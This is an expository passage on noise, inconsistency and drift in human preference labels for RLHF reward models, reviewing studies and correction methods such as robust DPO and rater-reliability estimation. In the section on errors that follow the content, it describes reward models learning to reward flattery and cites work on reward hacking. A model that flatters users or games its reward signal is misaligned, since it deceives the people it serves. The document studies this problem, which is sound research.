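Two raters may disagree because they want different things. Asking one person the same question twice rules out that explanation, at least if the gap is too short for lasting changes in taste.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of whether people repeat their judgements. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one answer drew on stored information about them and the other did not. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

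| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |

People who called an answer much better still failed to choose it again about a quarter of the time. Some of these changes may have been to "about the same", which this definition also counts as a change, rather than to the other answer. The sample is small, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points, or more if some of the ten people were much more consistent than others. Strong preferences were more consistent than slight ones, as one would expect, but the difference could easily be chance. The researchers also picked pairs of answers that differed substantially, so people might be less consistent on closer pairs.

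If every pair had the same difference in utility, a 68% repeat rate would mean that people choose their usual favourite 80% of the time, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So 20% of labels would go against the person's usual preference, not 32%. Choosing the favourite 80% of the time corresponds to a difference in utility of about 1.4, somewhat more than the difference between the two bread answers.

By the same arithmetic, people who repeat their choices 74% of the time would be choosing their usual favourite about 85% of the time. A perfect reward model would always predict that favourite, so it would predict about 85% of choices correctly. The researchers' model, which they trained and tested only on strong preferences, predicted 72.8%. They describe this as approaching the 74% repeat rate, but that comparison understates how much the model could improve.

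The painting experts were more consistent. Zhao and colleagues repeated 30 pairs for each expert, and the experts gave the same verdict between 78% and 93% of the time. But they were trained specialists using a written rubric, and some may have remembered their answers, since as few as ten other pairs separated a repeat from the original. Their choices were also rarely circular. In at most 4.5% of an expert's triples, the expert chose one painting over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

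Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problem in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they score how harmful it would be to answer a request, both on scales of about 100 points. The researchers found pairs of similar items that the same person had judged, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

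Both figures include judgements that may be sensible. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, so in the other 71 the rater may have liked one response more. In PluriHarms, the researchers thought four of the seven pairs of requests should get different scores. In one pair, both requests asked how to gain children's trust online, but one specified children under 12 and the other teenagers. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the higher score to the request the researchers considered more harmful.

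The researchers' stricter count is more convincing. Three PluriHarms pairs made the same request in different words, and 17% of judgements on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person scored two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. Rewording that request lowered its score by 15 points on average, and adding more raters would not have removed this difference. Some people also gave very different scores to two versions of a question about security research, but the average scores were only one point apart. Rewording can therefore cause random error on one question and systematic error on another. However, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and someone else might see a real difference between ignoring alarms and suppressing an automatic shutdown.

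In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, response and model, but their scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. These cases show that large swings happen, but not how often, because the researchers selected all 44 for having scores at least 15 points apart. The scores are also ratings, so some of the swings may reflect moods that would cancel out if the person were comparing two responses.

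Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistent raters are more lenient about harm, which would matter for safety training. The less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm scores was −0.65. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 17 requests, compared with 11 when using only the less consistent half.

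However, the researchers' "inconsistency" score measures how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to random groups of requests that the same person had rated. It doesn't measure whether people give the same answer when asked twice. Someone who rates a harmless privacy question 10 and an invasive one 80 counts as more inconsistent than someone who rates both 90, because the first person told them apart. The correlation could therefore mean that people who rate almost everything as harmful make fewer distinctions. A developer who filtered out the "inconsistent" raters might remove the most discerning ones, and would certainly make the labels stricter.

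### Error, values or no preference

Standard reward models treat disagreement as random error around a shared utility. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this disagreement is legitimate. For example, one Malaysian might accept 1957 as the year their country became independent, because the Federation of Malaya gained independence then, while another might accept 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Training on the majority's choice would treat the minority's answer as a mistake.

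Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts as acceptable or not, with three people per prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. The researchers see this as a hidden consensus that picking one winner would discard. But participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. The count is evidence that people often find more than one answer good enough, which a comparison can't reveal, but not that their disagreements follow from different values. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, and some describe coherent local or practical concerns.

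Ghafouri and colleagues take a third position, that some raters have no preference to measure. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people had no opinion but answered out of politeness. Ghafouri and colleagues think that raters do the same when they have to score "Hi there!". They distinguish this from a preference that people construct on the spot, which may depend on the wording or on what happens to come to mind. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that is worth learning, but they object to treating every label as at least that informative.

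The researchers classified 25 of the 44 repeated PRISM items as cases of no preference and 14 as constructed preferences. Most of the rest looked like carelessness, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that merely repeated the user's question. These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They decided that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted every greeting with inconsistent scores as a case of no preference. The scores alone don't show whether a rater had no preference or wasn't paying attention.

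People can also disagree because the question is open to interpretation. Someone who takes "better" to mean more informative will choose A, which gives causes of dense bread, and someone who takes it to mean more supportive may choose B, which offers reassurance. Each will repeat their answer next week. A developer could personalise the chatbot's replies if the two people want different things from it, but should rewrite the instructions if they only read them differently.

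Different evidence is needed to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | Same rater, asked again | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Changes sometimes, less often on clear-cut pairs | Averaging more labels gives a stable winner |
| Systematic error | Stays the same | An independent check shows that the judgement is wrong |
| Different values | Stays the same | The rater's choices on related questions fit together |
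| Different reading of the question | Stays the same | Disagreement shrinks when the instructions are clearer |
| No preference | Matches about half the time | The rater chooses "no preference" when it is an option |

Agreement between raters isn't enough to tell the explanations in the table apart, because any of them can produce disagreement. Repeating questions separates the explanations in which a rater's answers stay the same from those in which they change. In the three-day test, the repeat rate of 68% is too high for people with no preferences. The 59% rate for slight preferences is less clear, because choosing between the two answers at random would produce a rate at least that high nearly a quarter of the time.

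Telling a weak preference from none takes many repeats. Someone with the bread example's utilities would repeat a choice 61% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference, and reliably detecting that difference takes about 170 repeated comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At the lower rate, this would add about 5% to the cost of a large project. Twenty repeats could identify someone who clicks at random on obvious cases, but they leave a margin of error of more than 20 points for each rater, which is too wide to show whether a particular rater cares about the difference between A and B. A developer could not avoid the work by screening people in advance, because age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in the researchers' inconsistency measure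 in both datasets.

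## Training on labels that may be wrong

A developer can rarely check every label, so some errors end up in the training data. The harm depends partly on their number, but more on whether they favour one kind of response.

### Random flips

Suppose a fault in the rating page reverses a random 20% of the comparisons between the two bread answers. Raters choose A 73% of the time, so the share of labels that favour A is:

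0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.64

A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels estimates the difference in utility as 0.57 instead of 1, but still ranks A higher. In general, if raters choose A with probability p and the flip rate is ε, the recorded label favors A with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. For any flip rate below one half, this probability is above one half whenever p is.

Flipped labels shrink large reward differences the most. With 20% flips, no response can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so the fitted difference can't exceed 1.39, and a true difference of 4 is fitted as 1.32. The reward model still ranks an excellent answer above a terrible one, but it understates the gap, so the KL penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model than it should.

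Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how label noise affects trained policies. They used a large reward model as the source of correct labels for pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, then corrupted the labels in three ways that favoured no particular kind of response. Below 30% noise, ten extra points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, ten extra points could lower it by 20 to 30. This may be because the signal is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, so going from 10% to 20% flips leaves three quarters of the signal, but going from 40% to 45% halves it. Training still improved the model at 45% noise. Strengthening the KL penalty generally didn't help.

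Approvals need two error rates, because people may click thumbs-up by mistake more often than thumbs-down, or the reverse. Let μ be the rate of false disapproval, the chance that a rater who approves is recorded as disapproving, and ν the rate of false approval. If a is the true approval rate, then:

observed approval = ν + (1 − μ − ν) × a

If 10% of approvals are recorded as disapprovals (μ) and 30% of disapprovals as approvals (ν), A's recorded approval rate rises from 62% to 67% and B's from 38% to 53%. The ranking stays the same as long as both responses have the same error rates and μ + ν is below 1. However, the zero point shifts, so B now appears acceptable to most raters.

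### Errors that follow the content

Now suppose that B flatters the baker, and that the flattery persuades half of the raters who would otherwise have turned B down. For approvals, half of the 62% who would have disapproved of B now approve, which raises B's approval rate to 69%, above A's 62%. For comparisons, half of the 73% who would have chosen A now choose B, so A wins 37% of the time and the fitted difference is −0.55. The ranking reverses in both formats, and persuading about 39% of these raters for approvals, or about 32% for comparisons, would be enough to reverse it.

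More data makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer. A has a 12% chance of winning a majority by luck with ten comparisons, but only about a 0.2% chance with 100.

The error also spreads beyond the bread question, because a reward model scores features of the text. If bakers approve flattering answers, the model may also reward flattery in answers about tax. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, learned reward functions often put more weight on length and on agreement with the user than on factual correctness, largely because raters can't always judge what they are shown. The paper proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match what the rater really values.

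*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the reward model. It builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors, using a statistical penalty that pushes most factors towards zero. The penalty should help remove cues that predict the labels only weakly, but it is less likely to remove flattery if flattery predicts approval as well as quality does.

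### Correcting for a known flip rate

Random flips are easier to deal with, because a developer who knows the flip rate can correct the loss. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss when the label favours A, and ℓ(B) the loss when it favours B. The aim is a corrected loss, ℓ*, whose average over the random flips equals the ordinary loss on the rater's real choice. If the rater chose A, this requires:

(1 − ε) × ℓ*(A) + ε × ℓ*(B) = ℓ(A)

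The equation for a rater who chose B is the same with A and B swapped. Solving the two together gives:

ℓ*(A) = [(1 − ε) × ℓ(A) − ε × ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

Swapping A and B gives ℓ*(B). Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derived this correction for DPO in *Provably Robust DPO* and showed that it also works for reward models.

Substituting both corrected losses into the first equation shows that the correction is unbiased. The ℓ(B) terms cancel, and the coefficients of ℓ(A) add up to [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which is 1. In the bread example, with scores of 1 and 0, the ordinary losses are 0.31 for A and 1.31 for B. At a flip rate of 20%, the corrected losses are −0.02 for a label that favours A and 1.65 for one that favours B. If the rater chose A, the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, which equals the ordinary loss for A.

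The price is variance. For a given choice by the rater, the variance of the corrected loss is:

ε(1 − ε) × (ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))² / (1 − 2ε)²

Here that is 0.44 at a flip rate of 20%, 6 at 40% and 625 at 49%. Chowdhury and colleagues note that leaving out the division by 1 − 2ε keeps the variance bounded and doesn't move the minimum. But it also shrinks the signal, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. They prove that the corrected method needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO needs with clean labels. For the two bread answers, the exact figures are slightly higher:

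| Flip rate | Labels that favour A | Fitted difference, uncorrected | Comparisons needed to match 100 clean ones, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 172 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 326 |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 768 |
| 40% | 55% | 0.19 | about 3,150 |
| 45% | 52% | 0.09 | about 12,700 |

Label smoothing, a popular alternative, treats every label as partly wrong by adding a little of the opposite label's loss. This makes the model less confident but doesn't undo the flips, because smoothing has the same effect as a second round of random flips. With 20% flips and 20% smoothing, the fitted difference falls from 0.57 to 0.34.

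Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction on a model that continued film reviews, after flipping 40% of the labels. A sentiment classifier scored the results. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88, label smoothing 0.83, and the corrected version 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model instead, smoothing helped, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87, while the full correction raised it to 0.94. These conditions favored the method because the flips were random and the researchers knew the rate.

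*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports weaker results for the same correction. Each policy competed against one trained by DPO on clean labels. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 30%, ordinary DPO won 40.7% of the time, the corrected version 45.3%, and label smoothing 36.8%. A new method that gives suspect pairs less weight won 53% to 55%, and did slightly better at 30% flips than at 10%. Undoing the flips could at best match clean training, which would mean winning about 50% of the time, so some of the new method's gain must come from another effect of the weights.

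In practice the developer also has to estimate the flip rate, which can't be done from the labels on one pair alone. If 64% of labels favour A, the true difference could be 0.57 with no flips, 1 with a 20% flip rate, or 1.71 with a 30% flip rate. With a 36% flip rate, the corrected estimate is infinite.

Many votes for the weaker response are honest, so counting them all as flips overstates the error rate. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation that drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model. Even with no added errors, 33.6% of the labels favored the response with the lower score. In the bread example, 27% of honest votes go to B. Treating those votes as flips and correcting for a 27% flip rate would raise A's share from its real 73% to 100%.

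### Estimating error rates from a few clean labels

The same approach works for approvals, and it can even undo systematic error if the developer knows the error rates for each response. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use these corrected losses:

- **Thumbs-up:** [(1 − ν) × ℓ(up) − μ × ℓ(down)] / (1 − μ − ν)
- **Thumbs-down:** [(1 − μ) × ℓ(down) − ν × ℓ(up)] / (1 − μ − ν)

The corrected estimates are provably unbiased when the error rates are right and μ + ν is below 1. With flattery, ν is 50% for B and zero for A. B's observed approval of 69% is therefore corrected to (0.69 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 38%, which is the true figure.

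But a developer who saw only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings couldn't know that flattery had produced nearly half of B's approvals, because an honest approval rate of 69% would look the same. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to work out the rates for individual responses, so they add a small set of labels they trust.

The method trains a small network to guess the error rates μ and ν for each response, and uses the guesses to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. It compares these estimates with the trusted labels through optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Two responses are close if they have similar text and similar labels. Training adjusts the guessed error rates to minimize the total distance, and the reward model then learns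 from the corrected losses.

The researchers tested this on three public datasets, including UltraFeedback. They turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels, kept 5% clean, and flipped some of the rest with a probability that varied by response. On HelpSteer, a set of human ratings of helpfulness, the uncorrected model predicted the clean test labels worse than a constant guess (an R² of −0.19, where 1 is perfect). Correcting with one error rate for all responses raised this to 0.10, and estimating separate rates raised it to 0.34. The gains on the other two datasets were smaller, from 0.38 to 0.48 and from 0.65 to 0.80. Using more than about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data, brought little further benefit.

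This is good evidence that when error rates vary with the response, the correction needs to vary too. But the clean labels and the test labels came from the same ratings, so the experiment can't show whether those ratings were biased. If the trusted raters also liked flattery, the method would preserve that bias.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

When several people judge each pair, a developer can look for unreliable raters instead of unreliable responses. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes each rater with a table of the probabilities that they say "A", "tie" or "B" for each possible true answer. Neither the true answers nor the tables are known in advance, so the procedure uses its current tables to estimate the true answers, uses those answers to update the tables, and repeats both steps until the estimates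 stabilize.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the chance that A is the true answer is:

(0.6² × 0.1) / (0.6² × 0.1 + 0.4² × 0.9) = 0.2

A second step gives more weight to pairs on which the reliable raters agree. The researchers applied both steps to MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, and to a similar set called HelpSteer2. The two steps raised the win rate of a Llama model trained on MultiPref with DPO from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers and the scoring adjusts for length. The win rate was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the extra weight for agreement, so most of the gain came from the reliability estimates. But on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult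 user questions, the score of a Qwen model trained on MultiPref with DPO fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Huang and colleagues found that the lowest reliability scores on MultiPref belonged mainly to people who had judged very few pairs, so the scores reflected a lack of data more than carelessness. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers used each judgement's position in the list as a stand-in, but judgements in the same position may not all come from the same person.

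Shared errors are a deeper problem because the procedure estimates raters' reliability from their patterns of agreement. If flattery sways most raters, the procedure will score them as reliable and the one who resists as unreliable.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Raters may also make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when both answers are long. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a flip rate for each pair from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is to the model, and the size of the difference in reward. If p is the predicted chance that raters prefer the recorded winner, and ε is now the flip rate for that pair, the loss is:

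−log((1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p))

A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no effect on training. If the rate is above 50%, the method trains the policy towards the response labelled as worse. The method alternates between updating the policy and updating the flip-rate model.

To test this, the researchers scored each pair with a randomly generated formula based on its features, and reversed the labels of the pairs that scored above a cut-off. They then trained a small model on UltraFeedback and checked how often it ranked clean test pairs correctly:

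| Share of labels reversed | DPO | Correction with one flip rate | Flip rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 70% | 73% |
| 20% | 59% | 62% | 70% |
| 40% | 52% | 48% | 71% |

The simulated errors were easy to find because the probability of a reversed label had a correlation of 0.95 with the average length of the two responses. Most errors were in long pairs, so the policy could learn the right pattern from short ones. Human errors probably don't follow such a simple rule. The differences between methods were also smaller when a language model judged the policies' own answers. With 40% of labels reversed, the new method won 70% of comparisons against the starting model, and DPO won 64%.

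The theory also has a gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the right answer if the flip rates are correct, and that the flip rates converge if the policy's predictions are correct, but neither is correct at the start of training. In the flattery example, where A wins 37% of comparisons, two explanations fit the labels equally well. Either B is better and nobody made a mistake, or A is better and 79% of labels are flipped. Other pairs might help decide between them, but only if raters judge those pairs by the same standard. If people like detail in short answers but find it tiresome in long ones, the method could mistake a real preference for an error and reverse it.

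*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves suspicious labels out of training. Its method also matches responses by similarity of text and label, but needs no clean set. It compares the noisy labels with the reward model's predictions and drops the responses that match worst. A response with a thumbs-down is likely to be dropped if the model predicts approval for similar responses. The developer sets the share of responses to drop equal to the estimated share of wrong labels.

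With 20% of labels flipped, this method raised R² on HelpSteer from 0.09 to 0.31. The best of the other methods reached 0.28. The effect on trained policies was smaller. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the share of safe responses from a Qwen model rose from 72.7% to 74.5%.

Pan and colleagues warn that the method may fail when errors look like a systematic pattern, as they do when raters approve of flattery. If most flattering responses have a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down from a rater who noticed the flattery looks out of place.

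### Is 39% of HH-RLHF wrong?

To choose how much to drop, a developer needs an estimate of the error rate. The same paper gives estimates for five datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human comparisons between chatbot replies:

| Dataset | Labels checked | Labels flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
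| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The counts come from Cleanlab, a program that flags a label if a classifier is confident enough in the opposite answer. Pan and colleagues call the share of flagged labels an estimated noise ratio, but report no human check of those labels.

The high figure for HH-RLHF may come partly from turning comparisons into single labels. The sample size is 321,600, almost exactly twice the roughly 161,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues count in Anthropic's data. Pan and colleagues seem to have split each pair into two labels, "good" for the winner and "bad" for the loser. A middling answer about bread would be "good" when it beat B and "bad" when it lost to A. A classifier that reads one response at a time has to disagree with one of these labels, although both raters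 chose sensibly. The three datasets with low estimates have ratings of single responses, which don't cause this problem.

Genuine variation in preferences would also cause labels to be flagged. A classifier with the exact preference rates for the two bread answers would predict A and flag the 27% of labels that favored B. For pairs with a utility difference of 0.45, it would flag 39% of labels even if none were mistaken. The 48% flagged in SHP is close to the 50% expected from a classifier that had learned nothing, so it may reflect a poor classifier more than wrong labels.

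There is also direct evidence against the 39% being random flips. Gao and colleagues list earlier results in which language models acting as raters disagreed with the reference labels for Anthropic's data about 28% to 30% of the time. If 39% of the human labels were random flips, even a perfect judge would disagree with 39% of them.

This argument doesn't rule out systematic errors, which a language model might share with the human raters. But Cleanlab would tend to miss them, because a classifier trained on the labels would learn the same bias. The 39% therefore includes labels that are not errors and leaves out systematic errors. Having people recheck a random sample of flagged and unflagged pairs would give a much better estimate.

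Other published figures have a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues put the share of noisy preferences at 20% to 40%, but "noisy" there means that a label disagrees with a reference, such as an expert's choice. A label can disagree with a reference without being wrong, since two honest raters with the same utilities would disagree about the bread answers 39% of the time.

### Do corrections silence minorities?

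A label that disagrees with the majority may come from someone who wants something different, so methods for removing noise may also remove these people's preferences.

Correcting for label noise can erase a real difference in preferences. In the earlier chatbot example, 70% of users are experienced bakers and 30% are beginners, who mostly prefer B. Across all users, A wins 59% of comparisons. A developer would see the same result if everyone preferred A 73% of the time and 30% of labels were flipped. Correcting for a 30% flip rate would produce an estimate of 73%, which is the experienced bakers' rate, and erase the beginners' preference. The developer could not detect this mistake from pooled data on these two answers, however much they collected.

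This can easily happen, as in CleanRM's own illustration of noise, where one response offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Pan and colleagues say that both are appropriate and that neither quality matters more to everyone, yet they treat the practical response as the true preference and votes for the empathetic one as possible noise. A vote from the beginner who wants reassurance about a dense loaf would be treated the same way. Asking experts for the clean labels doesn't settle whose preference is true either. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that even experienced moderators disagree substantially about the same content.

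However, the objection applies to some methods more than others. With β equal to 1 and a starting policy that gives each answer half the time, the choice of method changes how often the chatbot gives A:

| Treatment of the disputed labels | Policy's probability of A |
|---|---|
| Drop the pair | 50% |
| Train on all labels as they are | 59% |
| Treat the beginners' votes as flips | 73% |

Dropping the pair removes both the majority's and the minority's votes and leaves the policy unchanged, which suits the beginners better than training on everyone's votes. Dropping or correcting only the dissenting votes moves the policy towards the majority.

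Huang and colleagues' method excludes many disputed pairs and gives others less weight. It excludes pairs that it infers to be ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under ordinary voting. Among the pairs it keeps, a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters counts for 58% as much as a unanimous vote when the scaling constant is 1. But people who regularly disagree with the majority may get low reliability scores, which reduces their influence on every pair they judge. The researchers describe the inferred preference as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer, but their method trains the policy on it as if it were correct.

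Training on all the labels without correcting for noise also does little to protect the minority. With β at 0.1, the resulting policy answers with A 98% of the time, although 41% of votes went to B. A single policy with a weak penalty will mostly give the answer the majority prefers, with or without a correction for noise.

The 2026 experiments can't show how much the corrections harm minorities in practice. The simulations started from labels the researchers assumed were right, so every dissenting label they added was an error. Huang and colleagues used real disagreements, but a language model judged the resulting answers, and they didn't report whether the model served the raters who lost influence less well. A developer could test this by keeping some of each rater group's judgements out of training and checking whether the correction makes the reward model worse at predicting any group's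 choices.

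## Standards and preferences that change over time

A label can also conflict with the rest of the data because it is old. Someone who gave an answer a thumbs-up last year and gives the same answer a thumbs-down today may have become harder to please (threshold drift) or may now want a different kind of answer (preference change). Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of threshold drift, but they can still become outdated when preferences change.

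### Pooling old and new labels

Suppose the people asking about dense bread raise their approval threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 halfway through data collection. Approval of A falls from 62% to 38%, the same rate B had before the change. If the developer collected B's labels before the change and A's after it, the pooled data show a tie, and a bigger rise in the threshold would put B ahead.

That timing is plausible because a policy that is learning to answer well gives mostly B at first and mostly A later. Raters therefore judge A, the better answer, by the stricter standard. If B makes up 90% of the early responses and A makes up 90% of the later ones, the estimated difference in utility is 0.19 instead of 1. If raters judge A and B equally often in each period, the estimate is 0.94.

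The rise has no effect on comparisons, so one from three years ago is as useful as one from today.

If the two answers swap utilities instead, A's share of comparisons drops from 73% to 27%. Pooling equal numbers from before and after the swap gives 50%, so the Bradley–Terry model estimates a difference of zero, although raters had a clear preference in each period. Pooled approvals fail in the same way, because both answers end up with a 50% approval rate. If three quarters of the comparisons predate the swap, A wins 62% of them overall, and the developer trains the policy towards an answer that people no longer prefer.

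### Do raters' standards really move?

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) contains an unusually clear example of threshold drift. Two annotators judged whether uses of antithesis (phrasing such as "not X but Y") in research papers were annoying. One of them called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The jump corresponds to a threshold change of about 0.6 on the logistic scale. Items came in random order, and one of the gaps the study measured between groups of items did not change detectably, as expected if only the threshold had moved. The other annotator's rate stayed flat after the first fifth of the work, so the study gives little idea of how common such jumps are.

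Fatigue is harder to identify. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people labelling the sentiment of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh. Runs of five or more increased from the fifth batch onward, mostly in the work of two annotators, and agreement between annotators fell most steeply over the same period. This pattern suggests that people were labelling without much thought, although a less even mix of labels can also lengthen runs. The fall in agreement is the better evidence of fatigue, because independent labels in a 60/20/20 mix would also give runs of 1.8 on average.

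*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines the records of 2,571 people who labelled images, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One annotator improved over the first trials, stayed near-perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers chose that person because of the drift, so the case shows that such drift can happen but not how often. It also doesn't establish that the annotator's standards changed, because it measures accuracy, and a tired rater may make more random errors without becoming any stricter.

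Raters also react to what they have just seen. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, by Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, reports that in three crowdsourced datasets one item can affect the label on the next, and that a poor item can raise or lower the next rating. These effects mostly average out if the order is random, but not if a policy improves month by month, because later raters see every answer among better ones.

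Raters who seldom see a bad answer may come to expect more and start to count mediocre ones as bad, much as the trainers in the COACH research praised less as the learner improved. Something similar happened in an experiment by Levari and colleagues, described in *When experience does not promote expertise*, where people sorting dots into blue and purple began to call purple dots blue as blue dots became rare. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports that people's idea of mental illness also widened when clear symptoms became rarer, though the effect was small. But rarity can have the opposite effect. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that people typically report fewer targets when targets are rare, and that telling them whether each answer was right can reverse this effect. It is therefore hard to predict whether a chatbot's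 raters would become stricter or more lenient.

A developer can also change the standard by accident. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that the structure of a labelling task can affect which texts people label as hate speech or offensive language. The researchers call this "researcher-induced concept drift" if the labels from different structures are equally valid. The study covers task structure rather than guidelines, but rewriting the guidelines halfway through a project could cause a similar shift.

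### People who judge AI repeatedly

Little of this evidence comes from people rating AI output, and few studies follow such raters over time. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that RLHF collects judgements at the moment of interaction, often before users know whether the advice worked.

Participants in every condition of *Tailored to you* (2026) found the chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also reports significant week-by-week changes in how people perceived a chatbot made for the study. The few longitudinal studies of chatbot users don't suggest that people simply get stricter, and a developer watching approval rates could mistake users' growing familiarity with a model for an improvement in the model.

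*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes something closer to preference change. In their first conversation, people found a chatbot that sought a relationship with them 11 percentage points more engaging than one that avoided it. Its appeal declined over a month as they got used to the warmth. First-day comparisons between the two chatbots would therefore overstate how engaging people later find the relationship-seeking one. None of these studies had people re-rate a fixed set of responses, which would separate changes in the raters from changes in the conversations.

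The most detailed data on comparisons over time come from *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), in which members of the public chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, in which the same six pairs each appeared twice. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated pair went against their more common choice, depending on the pair. For someone flipping a coin, the figure would be between 34% and 38%.

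To look for real change behind these reversals, the researchers trained a separate model on each session's choices and compared the models' predictions. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. Steady random error would reduce agreement equally however far apart the sessions were, so the decline suggests a small real change.

The 153 people who were least stable by both measures provide stronger evidence. In three of the four sessions tested, models trained on one of their sessions made more errors as more choices passed. Growing fatigue could also explain this, because tired people are harder to predict even if their preferences stay the same. Keswani and colleagues also report that this group's weighting of patient characteristics shifted greatly over time, with a correlation of 0.74. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measure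 adds up the changes between sessions, so it can never fall and noise alone would make it rise.

About half the participants belonged to groups that came to rely on fewer patient characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the change if it reflects better-formed preferences, and perhaps ignore it if it reflects fatigue. They recommend also asking people for their reasons, because the cause can't be identified from the choices alone.

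### A Bradley–Terry model with dates

If preferences do change, the utilities in the Bradley–Terry model can depend on the time t at which the rater makes the comparison:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(u_t(x, A) − u_t(x, B))

This is the dynamic Bradley–Terry model. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use it to adapt DPO to changing preferences. They want the reward at the present time, T, but have only earlier comparisons, so they give older ones less weight:

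L = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) × log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

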